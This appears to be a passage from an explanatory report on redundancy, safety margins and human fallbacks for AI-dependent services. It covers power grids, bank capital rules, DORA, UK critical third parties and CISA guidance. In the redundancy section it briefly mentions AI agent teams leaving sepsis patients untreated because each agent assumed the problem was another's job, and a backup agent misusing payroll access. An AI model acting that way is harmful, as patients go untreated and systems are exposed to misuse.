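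### Margins that regulators already require

Power grids have one of the simplest rules for margin. The N-1 rule requires operators to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single important element, such as a line or a generator. If two lines that can each carry 100 megawatts supply a city, the operator may send only 100 megawatts through them together, so half their capacity is margin. With three such lines, the limit is 200 of 300 megawatts, and the margin is a third.

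Like the railway stopping rule, the N-1 rule doesn't require operators to know how often failures happen, but it protects against only one loss at a time. On August 9, 2019, after a lightning strike in England, a gas plant and an offshore wind farm lost output almost simultaneously. The grid operator had about 1,000 megawatts of backup power, enough for the largest single loss it had planned for, but the total loss was nearly 1,900 megawatts. Automatic relays cut power to about 1.1 million customers for less than an hour to save the rest of the grid.

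Planners also decide how many spare power plants a country needs. The British government set its standard in 2013 with a break-even calculation much like the company's. An extra megawatt of capacity cost about £47,000 a year, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand cost customers about £17,000. So building more capacity was worthwhile until expected shortages fell to 47/17, or about 2.8 hours a year, which the government rounded to 3. Many North American planners instead aim for a shortage on no more than one day in ten years.

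Calculations of how much spare capacity to keep can fail when plants break down for a shared reason. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas stopped power plants and the gas wells that supplied them. Spare plants that froze too were little help. The grid operator ordered power cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

Banks keep a margin called capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the international rules that followed the 2008 crisis, a bank needs common equity of at least 4.5% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more, plus a buffer of 2.5%. It may use the buffer in bad times, but must then limit dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt the buffer. The largest banks need between 1% and 3.5% more because their failure would hurt so many others. This extra requirement addresses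 the same problem as the company that bears a quarter of the loss. Regulators also set a minimum that ignores differences in risk between assets, in case the risk estimates are wrong.

An emergency center could treat spare staff like a bank's capital buffer, using them on a busy night but restoring the reserve before spending the savings elsewhere. The comparison is limited because capital can cover almost any financial loss, while a spare call-taker can help only with work they know how to do.

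### When redundancy backfires

Adding protection can make a system less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that adding guards to nuclear plants after the attacks of September 11, 2001, might reduce security. One danger is that a guard could help thieves. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, the chance of having at least one such guard is 2% in a force of 20 and almost 10% in a force of 100. Guards may also work less carefully because they count on one another, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

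All three problems have parallels in AI. A backup agent with access to the payroll system is one more agent that could misuse it. The AI teams left sepsis patients untreated partly because each agent assumed the problem was another agent's job. And county officials who have a second AI dispatcher may feel safe enough to cut more call-takers.

Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added other ways extra guards could do harm and cited interviews suggesting that some had occurred at American plants. But it also pointed out that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, though real guards might behave differently.

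The beta-factor model gives a rough idea of when a backup does more harm than good. If an AI fails once in 1,000 demands and shares 5% of its failures with its backup, the backup prevents about 95 failures per 100,000 demands. If the switch between them causes 2 new failures per 100,000 demands, the backup is still clearly worth having. But if the AI fails only once in 100,000 demands, the same backup prevents about 0.95 failures and causes 2. Sagan's objection therefore becomes stronger as AI becomes more reliable. It is weaker against protections with no switch, such as a spending cap or an account with little money in it.

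### What else the money could buy

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Wealth saves lives, because richer people can afford better food, housing and medical care. Spending on a protection that nobody ever needs makes people poorer and can therefore lead to deaths.

Published estimates of how much spending leads to one extra death range from roughly $10 million to more than $100 million. They are uncertain partly because illness also makes people poor. At $10 million, spending on the company's manual team would lead to one extra death every five years. If a long failure happens about once in 29 years, the team would have to save about six lives each time to offset those deaths. At $100 million, saving one life per failure would be more than enough.

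But the company's team prevents $2.72 million in losses for every $2 million it costs. It makes people richer on average, so Wildavsky's argument supports keeping it. The objection applies to margins that cost more than they save, unless they also protect enough lives. Some margins cost very little. Newman and colleagues' forester gave up less than 2% of the yield to make the largest fires much rarer.

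Wildavsky preferred general resources, which people could use against any danger, over special defenses against dangers they had only guessed at. Under his approach, people would learn from small failures and respond to each new problem as it appeared, though they can only do this if they survive the first failure. Trained staff with time to spare fit this advice well, while a backup that guards against one imagined AI fault may not.

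### The cost of practicing the old method

Having people practice without AI so they can take over when it fails can mean giving some patients worse service. The colonoscopy studies allow a rough estimate of how much practice is justified. AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points in the combined trials, and the Polish doctors' detection rate without AI was 6 points lower after they had begun using it. If regular practice without AI would prevent that whole loss, the AI is unavailable for 1% of examinations, and growths missed in practice count the same as those missed in outages, a hospital could justify practicing on at most about 0.74% of its patients. For a doctor who performs 300 colonoscopies a year, that is about two examinations a year, which is probably too few to preserve much skill.

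The objection seems right for colonoscopy, and a hospital would do better to find ways of practicing that don't affect patients. The same goes for driving. Human drivers have had more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, so making people drive on public roads just to stay in practice would cause many injuries.

The argument is much weaker where one outage could kill many people, or where practice harms nobody. Pilots can practice in simulators, and the county's call-takers can practice on recorded calls. This takes staff time, but nobody receives worse care because of it.

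### European rules for banks

Financial firms face some of the most detailed rules about relying on outside technology. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Its articles on backups and suppliers don't mention AI, but they cover information technology broadly.

DORA requires financial firms to back up all critical components and, except for the very smallest firms, to maintain enough redundant capacity for their business needs. Firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year, including switching from the main system to the backup. For outside services that support important functions, they also need a tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting their business. Before signing such a contract, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already relies on that supplier or a closely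 connected one.

The law also directs regulators to write testing standards for cases where a service stops or its quality becomes unacceptable, both of which can happen with AI.

DORA doesn't specify how many people must be able to do the work by hand or how often they must practice. It requires central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds, to have an adequately staffed second site far enough away to have different risks. An ordinary bank could apparently meet the redundancy requirement with a second AI system. Using several suppliers is optional. The European Central Bank has advised financial firms to plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. Such fallbacks would help with many outages but much less with errors that different models share.

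European regulators can also supervise the most important suppliers directly. They named 19 of them in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported that officials meeting in Paris on December 2, 2026, expected specialist AI developers to qualify eventually, though they gave no timetable. Supervisors can inspect a designated supplier, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties, but the banks remain responsible for their own continuity plans.

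### British rules for banks

British regulators start from the harm a failure would do. Banks and insurers must identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption that customers or the financial system could bear. Since March 2025, the rules have required them to be able to stay within those tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. A bank that decides customers can manage without payments for a day must be able to restore them within a day, even if it thinks the failure is unlikely.

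This avoids much of the difficulty of estimating small probabilities, and it makes banks consider harm to other people. But banks still have to choose the scenarios. If managers think a week without their AI supplier is implausible, they may never test whether staff could cope.

The British government has a separate regime for critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Its reasoning is similar to the argument about who bears the loss. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) cites a 2021 finding by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that growing reliance on a few providers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly.

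The first four designations of critical third parties took effect on July 13, 2026, and cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026) reported five more in November in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, although the cloud companies sell access to AI models. Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the government to designate AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see".

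Designated suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Financial firms are still responsible for their own contingency planning, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems. The figure shows how widespread the dependence is, but not how many firms could manage without the AI.

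### Guidance for industrial plants

The most specific advice on AI fallbacks for power stations, water utilities and factories is voluntary. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 with other American agencies and partners in six other countries. The document recommends that every process using AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. It advises operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's results must become before they switch, and to add ways of bypassing or replacing the AI to their emergency procedures. It also suggests asking vendors whether their products can work without a constant internet connection.

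In their guidance, CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need in an outage, and they recommend training to maintain those skills. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. This advice covers more of the human fallback than the DORA articles do, but it leaves operators to decide how many trained people to keep, how often they should practice and how long they must be able to run the plant by hand. A water utility under pressure to cut costs could ignore all of this advice without breaking any rule in the document.

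A better fallback rule could require each operator to state how much of its normal work it can do without AI and for how long, and to prove it in a drill at a realistic load. The operator could then choose people, older software, stored supplies or some combination. Regulators would still have to decide who pays. The British authorities are consulting until January 19, 2027, on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers, but a bank still pays for its own spare staff.
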